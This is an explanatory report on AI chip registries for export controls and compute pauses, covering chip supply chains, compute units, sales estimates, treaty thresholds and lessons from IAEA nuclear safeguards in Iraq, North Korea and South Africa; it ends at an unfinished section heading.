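# Which AI chips a policy covers: defining the population for export controls and compute pauses, and what a complete count means

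## AI chips, how they are counted, and why governments want a list

A chip registry is a list of individual computer chips, or of shipments of them, with serial numbers, owners or locations. How complete a registry is depends on the covered population, which is the full set of chips a policy applies to, whether or not anyone has listed them. Suppose that Nvidia, the American company that sells the most AI chips, kept a perfect list of every AI chip it had sold to buyers outside the United States. The list would be complete for a rule that governs only Nvidia's exports. It would be far from complete for an international agreement to halt the training of very large AI models, because developers can also train models on the Nvidia chips in American data centres, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the chips that Huawei sells in China.

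### From design to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need in training, when a developer builds a model from data, and in inference, when people use it. The best-known families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 at its release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. A list of AI chips is conceivable only because very few companies can make them.

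The first step in making an AI chip is design, which is done by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A designer knows exactly which models exist and what each can do, but it may not hold the production records. For example, Google decides the architecture of the TPU, but the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished chips to Google, according to the methodology for Epoch AI's chip-sales data. A regulator counting new TPUs might therefore do better to ask Broadcom than Google.

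Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan. TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips, prints circuits onto silicon wafers, and each wafer yields many dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing. TSMC could log every wafer by customer, but the log would give only a rough count of AI chips. Some dies on each wafer fail, so the number of wafers sets only an upper limit on the number of working dies. Most of the wafers are also for other products, such as phones, PCs and networking equipment, made on the same production lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025.

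High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to the logic die, comes from a separate industry. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and by the second half of 2025 the same four designers were using nearly all of it. The memory makers could report how many stacks they sold to each customer. Working out the number of chips from those sales would require more information, because the amount of memory per chip varies by model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and its B300 has 288.

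Then TSMC mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called advanced packaging. The AI chip first exists as one object at this step. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers take roughly 80–85% of TSMC's supply of this packaging, so the packaging records contain little besides AI chips. That makes packaging an attractive place to start a registry, at least for chips that pass through TSMC. TSMC's records would not show Ascend chips, which Huawei now builds through a different supply chain, or chips from the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon, which uses the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

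After packaging, most AI chips go into servers. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips. The assembler knows which chips went into which machine, but Nvidia may know only who the assembler is. Three direct customers made up about 36% of Nvidia's revenue in its accounts for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Libnanews' *Nvidia* points out that a direct customer can be a server builder or an integrator buying on behalf of several companies. Nvidia's invoices therefore do not necessarily name the final user of the chips.

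Data-centre operators can read the serial numbers off their machines, and few firms are involved here too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But a chip's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the most advanced models rent the chips they train on, and the evidence of what a renter did is in the cloud company's rental records.

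### Amounts, speeds and units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. The total number of FLOP in a training run is an amount of computation, as kilometres are an amount of distance. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, and it belongs to a chip. The two are related by

computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each (FLOP/s) × share of peak achieved × seconds.

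The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for a run of this size, and 10,000 would need 290. Real training runs fall well short of peak; at 40% of it, the larger cluster would take about ten weeks. Because a chip registry records how fast an owner's chips can compute, an inspector can use it to work out how soon the owner could reach a cap on the total amount of computation used in training. To determine whether the owner has reached the cap, the inspector also needs to know what the chips were running and for how long.

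A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations per second, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the bit length. American export law uses a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length. To put different chips on one scale, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the open dataset behind most public totals, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPU v7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100e.

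Measuring sales in H100e instead of number of chips can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20 chips, a model it had weakened to comply with export rules for China, and AMD sold about 34,000 MI300X chips. The H20s outnumbered the MI300Xs by about four to one but had less than half their total computing power, at 21,000 H100e compared with 46,000.

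Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation outside China. According to small print on his slide, Nvidia was counting two GPUs per chip, because each Blackwell package contains two dies. Epoch AI concluded that the figure was 3 million GPUs by the usual definition. Most Blackwells ship in a rack-sized system called the NVL72. A customs form might record it as one rack, while its owner would count 72 GPUs and Huang's method would give 144. Anyone who compares an export declaration with a factory record without checking the unit can wrongly conclude that half the chips are missing, or that there are twice as many as there should be.

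H100e is based on peak arithmetic speed, but a chip that serves users is often limited by its memory or by its connections to other chips. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that takes these limits into account. It estimates how many requests a chip could handle at once when the model is working as an agent through a long task. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit computing power and 4.6-fold on the index. Blackwell chips explain most of the gap. They made up about half of peak computing power by mid-2026 but 73% of inference capacity, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a check of the index with the model Kimi K3, the measured output of one Blackwell system was about half the calculated figure. Arithmetic speed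 remains the more natural measure for a limit on training, while the index is more useful to a government worried about how many copies of a model someone could run.

### Two policies that need a list

An export control forbids the sale of certain goods to certain countries or users unless the government grants a licence. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. It tightened them in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. A licence covers the sale, but for years afterwards the buyer can resell the chip or move it to a place the law forbids, which specialists call diversion. A registry that ties each serial number to an approved owner and site lets inspectors visit the site later and check that the chips are there. If a chip turns up elsewhere, officials can use the registry to identify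 the buyer who was supposed to have it. Each entry is useful by itself, even if the registry omits chips the control never covered.

A compute pause is an agreement that stops or caps AI training above a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP. No such agreement is in force, though several governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount. A pause would need to account for any chip that someone could use in a forbidden training run, regardless of who sold it or whether it crossed a border. Inspectors would use the registry to find sites with enough computing power for such a run, and then monitor what those machines do. If they had a separate estimate of how much computing power the world has produced, they could also subtract the registered amount to see how much might be running undetected. The entries therefore have to be accurate, as under an export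 control, and inspectors also need to know how much is missing.

### How many AI chips exist

No public registry covers the world's AI chips, so the total to subtract from has to be estimated. Epoch AI's sales dataset, last updated on 24 November 2026, is the most complete public attempt. Its analysts mostly estimate chip counts from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware each quarter, and the analysts split this among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divide by an estimated price for each model. They infer Google's purchases from Broadcom's revenue. For Amazon they rely mainly on a company statement, and for Huawei on other analysts' counts.

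Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the designers in its dataset had sold chips with a total computing power of about 20 million H100e, more than half of it in 2025. The number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, but this was a coincidence, because millions of small TPUs, each equal to a fraction of an H100, offset newer chips each equal to more than two. Nvidia had sold about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing power, or more than 13 million H100e. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 came to about 0.7 million H100e, and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips to about 0.9 million H100e. Most of the remaining 5 million or so H100e was Google's.

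Those figures describe a stock, the chips sold up to a date. The flow in a single quarter looks broadly similar. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same 8-bit definition of H100e, gives these sales for the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Designer | Computing power sold, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
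| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The stock has grown a great deal since then. In October 2026, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold per quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. Applied to the figures in the table, that rate implies about 13 million H100e of new sales in the first half of 2026 and a cumulative total above 30 million H100e by the end of June. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth gives a similar result. Google's part of the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power of the quarter before.

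The reliability of these estimates varies by company. For most of them, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, but the revenue model's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025 is still about 15% below the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. Amazon's chips have been the hardest to estimate. In January 2026 Epoch AI was relatively confident, according to a note in its data, that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips, and its central estimate was 2.5 million. On 5 February Amazon said the number was 1.4 million. For Huawei's 2025 output, Epoch AI's best estimate is about 800,000 Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department's was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, in which case much of the gap comes from counting different sets of chips.

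The totals also count all chips sold and delivered, including those not yet in operation. Allowing for a one-quarter lag between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power in operation at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e, compared with 20 million H100e sold. The dataset does not subtract chips that have broken or been retired.

Epoch AI's counts leave out some chips. They begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the others. They omit Meta's own chips, of which the company has deployed "hundreds of thousands", most of them probably weak older models. They also omit Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and chips from smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq, as well as gaming cards and the chips in self-driving cars, some of which can do small-scale AI work. Epoch AI thinks the omitted families of AI chips probably hold less than 10% of the world's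 AI computing power, but says its research on most of them was fairly shallow. That gap is tolerable in a study of the industry, but 10% of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e, nearly three times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei had sold in the previous two years.

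## How the aim of a policy decides which chips it must cover

Whether 2 million missing H100e matter depends on what the policy is for. A policy must cover a chip if leaving it out would allow the outcome the policy forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors could enforce international AI agreements, starts from the similar principle that wherever someone has enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under a control regime.

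The test must be applied to groups of chips, such as all those from one maker, all those in one country, or all those made before some date. The rule must cover a group if a developer could break the rule with the chips in it, alone or together with others that the rule leaves out. Testing one chip at a time would let the rule leave out every chip, one after another, because no single H100 can train a leading model in a useful time.

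### Four aims

Some policies aim to keep a class of product out of a country, as US export controls do with advanced AI chips and China. Such a policy must cover every maker of a listed chip and every place from which someone could ship one, including an American data centre selling off used H100s. It must also cover chips sold years before the rule began if they are still somewhere they could be smuggled from. It doesn't need to cover chips that had already reached China lawfully, or Huawei's Ascend chips, which are made and sold within China and so don't bring any listed American product into the country.

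A policy that aims to limit a rival's total computing power must cover chips wherever they come from. These include chips that Huawei sells within China, smuggled chips, weaker models designed to pass under the export limits, and older chips that still work. They also include chips in third countries that the rival's companies can rent. Because the aim concerns a total, each missing chip matters in proportion to its speed, and a good estimate can replace a list where listing every chip is impossible.

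An agreement to stop training above a threshold anywhere in the world has the widest reach, because it covers chips regardless of who sold them or which country they are in. It also has to cover chips made before it took effect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers regard AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues argue that a registry should include existing chips even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

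The fourth, more modest aim is to find out who holds large clusters, meaning many chips linked closely enough to work on one task. An American executive order of 2023, no longer in force, had this aim. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, its reporting duty applied to single data centres with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and networking of 100 gigabits per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. Such a rule covers chips of any make or age, and the population is whatever chips operators have connected on the reporting date. An owner with 90,000 H100s in each of two separate data centres would not have had to report either one. Fenwick warns that new methods of training across several sites, such as Google's DiPaCo, might let developers build leading models without triggering rules of this type.

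### Four proposals for a pause

The third aim requires a numerical limit, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP, and require inspections of every cluster above 16 H100e. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware, tracking and legal controls that would block runs above a limit. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would send the most advanced AI development through a single international body. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on the computation used to produce an AI model and the speed at which the model runs.

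| Proposal | Training banned above | Speed limit | Speed limit in H100s | Reporting, licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | none | – | 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | – | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 10,100 | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 101,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

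The conversions use an H100's peak 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations per second. Using its peak 8-bit speed instead would roughly halve each number of chips.

Two of the rows are less certain than they look. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals cite, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it as that paper's strict limit. Their reading is probably right, since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. The figures for *A Narrow Path* also come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Those figures are far from Miotti's earlier position. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* recommended a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT.

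Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, whereas the 2023 executive order applied the same number to the capacity of a data centre. Under Aguirre's limit, a company could own 300,000 H100s as long as no single AI system ran on more than about a third of them at full speed. Converting the limit into H100s therefore shows how large a permitted system could be, but not which data centres are small enough to leave out of the registry.

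Aguirre's caps also depend on whom the law can reach. In the example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the pause would apply to companies that are based or do business in the United States, or that use American-made chips. It would not apply to a Chinese developer that has no American business and trains on Ascend chips. By the test above, that developer's chips are still in the population if the aim is to stop such training everywhere. This is one reason Aguirre also wants an agreement that includes China.

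### From a threshold to a number of chips

To find out which chips a violator could use to break a compute limit, one has to decide how long the violator might be willing to wait. The number of chips needed is the limit divided by the operations one chip can perform in that time.

Assume 989 trillion operations per second and 50% of peak. Sixteen H100s then perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and they need 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. For 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 H100s need about 234 days. The same calculation gives the other values:

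| Threshold | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 15 days | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 146 days | 34 minutes | 7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 6 hours | 64 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 years | 2.3 days | 640 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 400 years | 23 days | 6,400 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4,000 years | 234 days | 64,000 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, half the time in the table, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. Their treaty would count operations as the higher of two totals: the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number in whatever format the developer used. Under that rule an 8-bit operation counts in full, so two years is the better estimate of how soon such a cluster could exceed their limit.

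To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator needs about 64,000 H100s, and few organisations own a data centre that large. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, 64 H100s are enough, so the policy must also cover chips at universities, start-ups, hospitals and small cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts (roughly the consumption of 10,000 H100s) and between 10,000 and 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts (roughly that of 100 H100s). Most of these buildings may contain no AI chips, but an inspector would have to rule them out.

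Lowering the threshold increases the number of owners in the population much more than it increases the computing power. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power keep it largely in sites that even a high threshold would catch. The owners added by a lower threshold are mainly small ones, who are the hardest to list.

A lower limit also makes large sites harder to supervise. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take most of a year to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives inspectors time to notice, but it could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon. Under the lower limit, knowing where the chips are is of little use unless someone also monitors what they are doing. A high limit still requires a careful list, because 100,000 H100s were only about 0.5% of the computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. A registry covering 99.5% of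 that computing power could therefore miss a cluster large enough to break the high limit.

Even a fixed limit covers a changing set of chips. As hardware improves, fewer chips can perform the same number of operations, so Aguirre expects a fixed cap to catch ever smaller clusters, perhaps eventually single GPUs. Better training methods also make smaller clusters a concern, because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a government trying to keep blocking whatever 10²⁷ FLOP can produce today would have to lower its limit to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. With today's chips, the smallest cluster of concern would shrink from 64,000 H100s to about 2,400.

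If this went on for long enough, the population would include ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which is probably the most contentious part of their treaty. For the registry, the purpose of this restriction is to keep the population small enough to list.

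### Covering chips and covering clusters

Scher and colleagues use the term "covered chip cluster" for existing hardware that must be declared and inspected. They define it as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more effective computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The computing threshold is 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which they also express in total processing performance, the measure used in export controls. The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips form a networked cluster if they are physically in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

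The paper's examples of covered clusters include one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and every supercomputer. Three servers with eight H100s each also qualify if they are in the same building, but two do not, because they have exactly 16 H100s and a cluster must have more than 16. Since chips in the same building count together, three university laboratories in one building that each own a single eight-GPU server jointly have a covered cluster, even though none of them owns one and the machines may never exchange data.

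Scher and colleagues added the memory condition to hinder illicit training spread over several small sites. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit with only ten H100e of computing power. Another version of the treaty has no memory condition, so the same ten chips would not be subject to inspection. That version appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

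A rule about chips and a rule about clusters require different registries. If a rule covers the H100 as a model, every H100 stays in the population from the factory until someone destroys it, and the registry must record its serial number and current holder. If a rule covers clusters, an H100 can enter or leave the population without changing itself. For example, if the rule covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, an owner with 16 in one office and 16 in another, unconnected, has none that are covered, but moving them into one room brings all 32 under the rule. To keep this registry correct, officials need to know where each chip is and what it is connected to, and to learn of changes quickly.

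The cluster rule spares small owners a lot of paperwork, but it also gives owners of large clusters a reason to split them. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would bar countries from breaking up clusters to escape the rule or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, make reasonable efforts to detect new clusters forming from loose chips, and treat broken chips as working ones until an international technical body had certified their destruction.

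For new production, the treaty covers individual chips instead of only clusters. Monitoring would start at fabrication and follow every new AI chip until its installation in a declared cluster. An H100 sitting alone in an office when the agreement begins could lawfully stay there unregistered, while an identical chip made the following month would be tracked from the factory. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all of them, whereas the old ones are already scattered. Countries would have 120 days to catalogue their clusters, and Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain after that.

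Much depends on that expectation. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would hold 16,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half if they could work together as efficiently as chips in one data centre. They cannot at present, because training needs fast links between chips. If someone did join them for a training run, the third network condition would immediately make them a covered cluster, but no inspector would have received a list of the sites. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training across distant sites.

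### Why 16?

An obvious objection to a limit of 16 H100s is that so few chips are far from dangerous. At 16-bit speed and half of peak, they would need about 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run, of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe. If better methods cut the required computation tenfold, and a pause should keep unmonitored owners at least 50 years from matching that run's result, the limit could be about 64 H100s. Many small organisations would then no longer need inspection.

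Most of this disagreement is about the training limit. The objection is based on treating the largest existing models as a safe reference point, whereas a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is 500 times stricter. In a post on the thresholds, MIRI explains that it chose 10²⁴ because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would require, so the team prefers a number well below the largest runs. The limit is slightly below the computation used for models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. The team also assumes that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, by which time the same computation would produce a more capable model. A reader of the post pointed out that existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP for its strictest class of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 uses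 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Those laws impose duties on large models without banning them, so their thresholds can be different.

With the ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit of 16 H100s is easier to defend. At 8-bit speed, an unmonitored cluster of that size would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban in two years. Scher and colleagues think the week-long training is probably acceptable and the two-year training impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect hardly any private individuals. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though the treaty allows a reduction to 8 if necessary. According to the version on the book's website, its limit is twice the one the book describes as clearly safe.

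The treaty's coverage of chips fits another of its limits less well. Scher and colleagues would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s could exceed that limit in 73 days at 8-bit speed, or 146 days at 16-bit. Their limited memory would rule out full retraining of the largest models, but many smaller ones are freely available for download. Some clusters of 16 or fewer could therefore do the training this ban forbids, so they belong in its population, but the treaty leaves them out.

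Lowering the threshold would not necessarily bring those clusters into the registry. MIRI concedes in its post that even clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

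## Correctness and completeness as separate tests of an inventory

If a country declares its clusters to an inspectorate, the inspectors need to check separately whether the registry is correct and whether it is complete, because it can pass either test and fail the other. A registry is correct if its entries are true, meaning that each listed chip exists and is what and where the registry says. It is complete if no chip in the covered population is missing from it.

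Take a very small country whose covered population is ten chips, six at a university and four in a company's warehouse, and three lists that officials might draw up:

| List | What it contains | Correct? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The six university chips, with the right address | Yes | No, four chips are missing |
| B | All ten chips, two with the wrong address, plus one scrapped last year | No, three of eleven entries are false | Yes |
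| C | Nine of the ten chips, plus one that never existed | No | No |

List C fails both tests, but its total is correct because the invented chip offsets the missing one. An official who compared only totals would accept it.

List A covers 60% of the chips. But if the university's chips are H100s and each chip in the warehouse is a newer model with the computing power of 2.5 H100s, the list covers only 6 of the country's 16 H100e, or 37.5% of its computing power.

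To test correctness, an inspector picks entries from the list at random and visits the chips. If 300 entries all prove true, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are false, since a list with 1% false entries would pass such a check only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same 300 visits provide no estimate of how many chips are missing from the list, because a missing chip has no entry to pick. To test completeness, the inspector has to find chips from a source other than the list, such as a building or a factory's production records, and check whether each one is listed.

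Survey statisticians deal with the same problem. They distinguish the target population, the group they want to learn about, from the sampling frame, the list they sample from. A pollster who wants the views of all adults but picks names from a telephone directory will miss everyone without a listed number, which statisticians call undercoverage. Calling more people from the same directory gives more precise estimates for the people listed in it but does not reduce the undercoverage.

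For a chip policy, the target population is all the chips the policy covers, and the frame is the registry. Undercoverage is the share of covered chips missing from the registry. The missing chips are unlikely to resemble the listed ones, because an owner who plans a forbidden training run has the strongest reason to stay off the list. Customs records, for example, would make a poor frame for a worldwide agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a country could get around them by making its own chips or using older ones.

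### What "complete" means in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has tested for both correctness and completeness for decades. Under its system of checks, called safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration. The agreement a state has signed determines what its declaration must include to be complete.

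An item-specific agreement, based on a 1965 document known as INFCIRC/66, applies safeguards only to the items it names. These are typically a reactor, fuel or heavy water that another country has supplied, and the state promises not to use them for any military purpose. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives two objectives for such agreements: to detect diversion of the listed material and to detect misuse of the listed facilities. A declaration is complete if it includes everything the agreement covers, so the state can leave out another reactor that it built without foreign help. A chip rule that applied only to exports would work in much the same way.

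Comprehensive agreements follow a later model, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires one from every member except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. These agreements cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium in peaceful nuclear activities within the state's territory or under its control anywhere. During the negotiations, the other drafters rejected one country's proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported. The IAEA's third objective in these states is therefore to detect undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole. A declaration is complete only if it includes all the material the state is obliged to declare, whether or not inspectors already know about it.

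A complete nuclear inventory can omit some uranium. Most safeguards procedures do not apply to uranium until it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. States can ask for exemptions for gram quantities in measuring instruments, and safeguards end once material is too dilute to recover. Similarly, a complete registry under a cluster rule can omit a small office's chips.

From 1974, states with very little nuclear material could sign a protocol that exempted them from filing an initial report and admitting inspectors. This removed most of the evidence the IAEA could have used to check whether a state had as little as it claimed. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the exemption was a weakness, and the revised protocol restores both duties. A chip agreement that excuses small owners from declaring anything would have the same weakness.

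### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found a secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad where they had been inspecting reactors for years. On 18 July 1991 the IAEA's board condemned Iraq for failing to declare material and activities.

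For two decades, the IAEA assessed one declared facility at a time and did not look for nuclear material elsewhere in a country. Inspectors could have confirmed every entry in Iraq's declaration and still missed the undeclared programme in the next building. The IAEA stayed within declared sites out of habit, as the agreements had never restricted inspectors to them. Between 1991 and 1993, its board confirmed that inspectors had both the right and the duty to check whether declarations were complete.

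Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told its board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country without knowing where to look. He wanted the agency to consider outside information, including from national intelligence services, while allowing for the motives of whoever supplied it.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country filed its initial report on 4 May, according to an IAEA account. Inspectors arrived that month. They took samples of plutonium and liquid waste at a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The IAEA records that North Korea had declared that both came from a single campaign in 1990 to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

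If that were true, the waste and the plutonium would have come from the same fuel, and their compositions should have matched, but they did not. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the analysis suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared. This evidence came from material the country had declared, so checks of declared items can reveal that a list is incomplete if those items carry traces of how they were made.

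The samples did not show how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images showed two structures of a type normally used to store nuclear waste, neither of which was in the initial report. According to a history on a United Nations website, the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise them. The inspectors wanted to sample the waste because it could help them work out how much plutonium the country had separated. They did not expect to find plutonium there. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, North Korean officials replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", according to the IAEA director general's account.

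Blix then demanded a special inspection, the procedure for going beyond the usual places and records. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military. On 25 February 1993 the board called access to the sites "essential and urgent", and on 1 April it reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. By then the IAEA had good evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but it could not measure how much was missing.

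### South Africa, from 1991

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September. Four days later, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether South Africa's inventory was complete, which led to the IAEA's 1992 *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*. The country had processed uranium for years without full inspection, so the inspectors had to reconstruct what the inventory should contain.

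In *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describe the work. A team of senior inspectors began in November 1991. They compared the declared stock with operating and accounting records from the time of production and analysed the material itself. Von Baeckmann and colleagues stress how much the team depended on South Africa's cooperation for access to closed plants and old operating records.

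The reconstruction relied on a simple balance. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, called tails. The process does not create or destroy uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails.

A hypothetical plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If its 99.6 tonnes of tails, the depleted uranium left over, are 0.352% uranium-235, they contain about 351 kilograms of it, which leaves 360 kilograms in the product. If the tails are really 0.327% uranium-235, the product contains about 25 kilograms more, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of enough for one bomb. An error of 0.025 percentage points in measuring the tails can therefore leave a bomb's worth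 of material undetected. Any count of missing chips made by subtracting registered chips from an estimate of world production has the same weakness.

In March 1993, about sixteen months after the team had started, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had made nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Von Baeckmann and colleagues put the number at seven. The IAEA added weapons specialists to the team and asked it to examine the abandoned programme as well. Later that year the agency reported that the enrichment plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with the natural uranium fed into it, given the uncertainties in such data.

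The 1991 inventory could have been complete despite the missing history. South Africa had dismantled the weapons before it signed the agreement, so an accurate list of its uranium on the signing date would not have included a bomb. A chip registry also lists what exists on a given date, so it can be complete without showing what the owners did with the chips before then.

### What the Additional Protocol added

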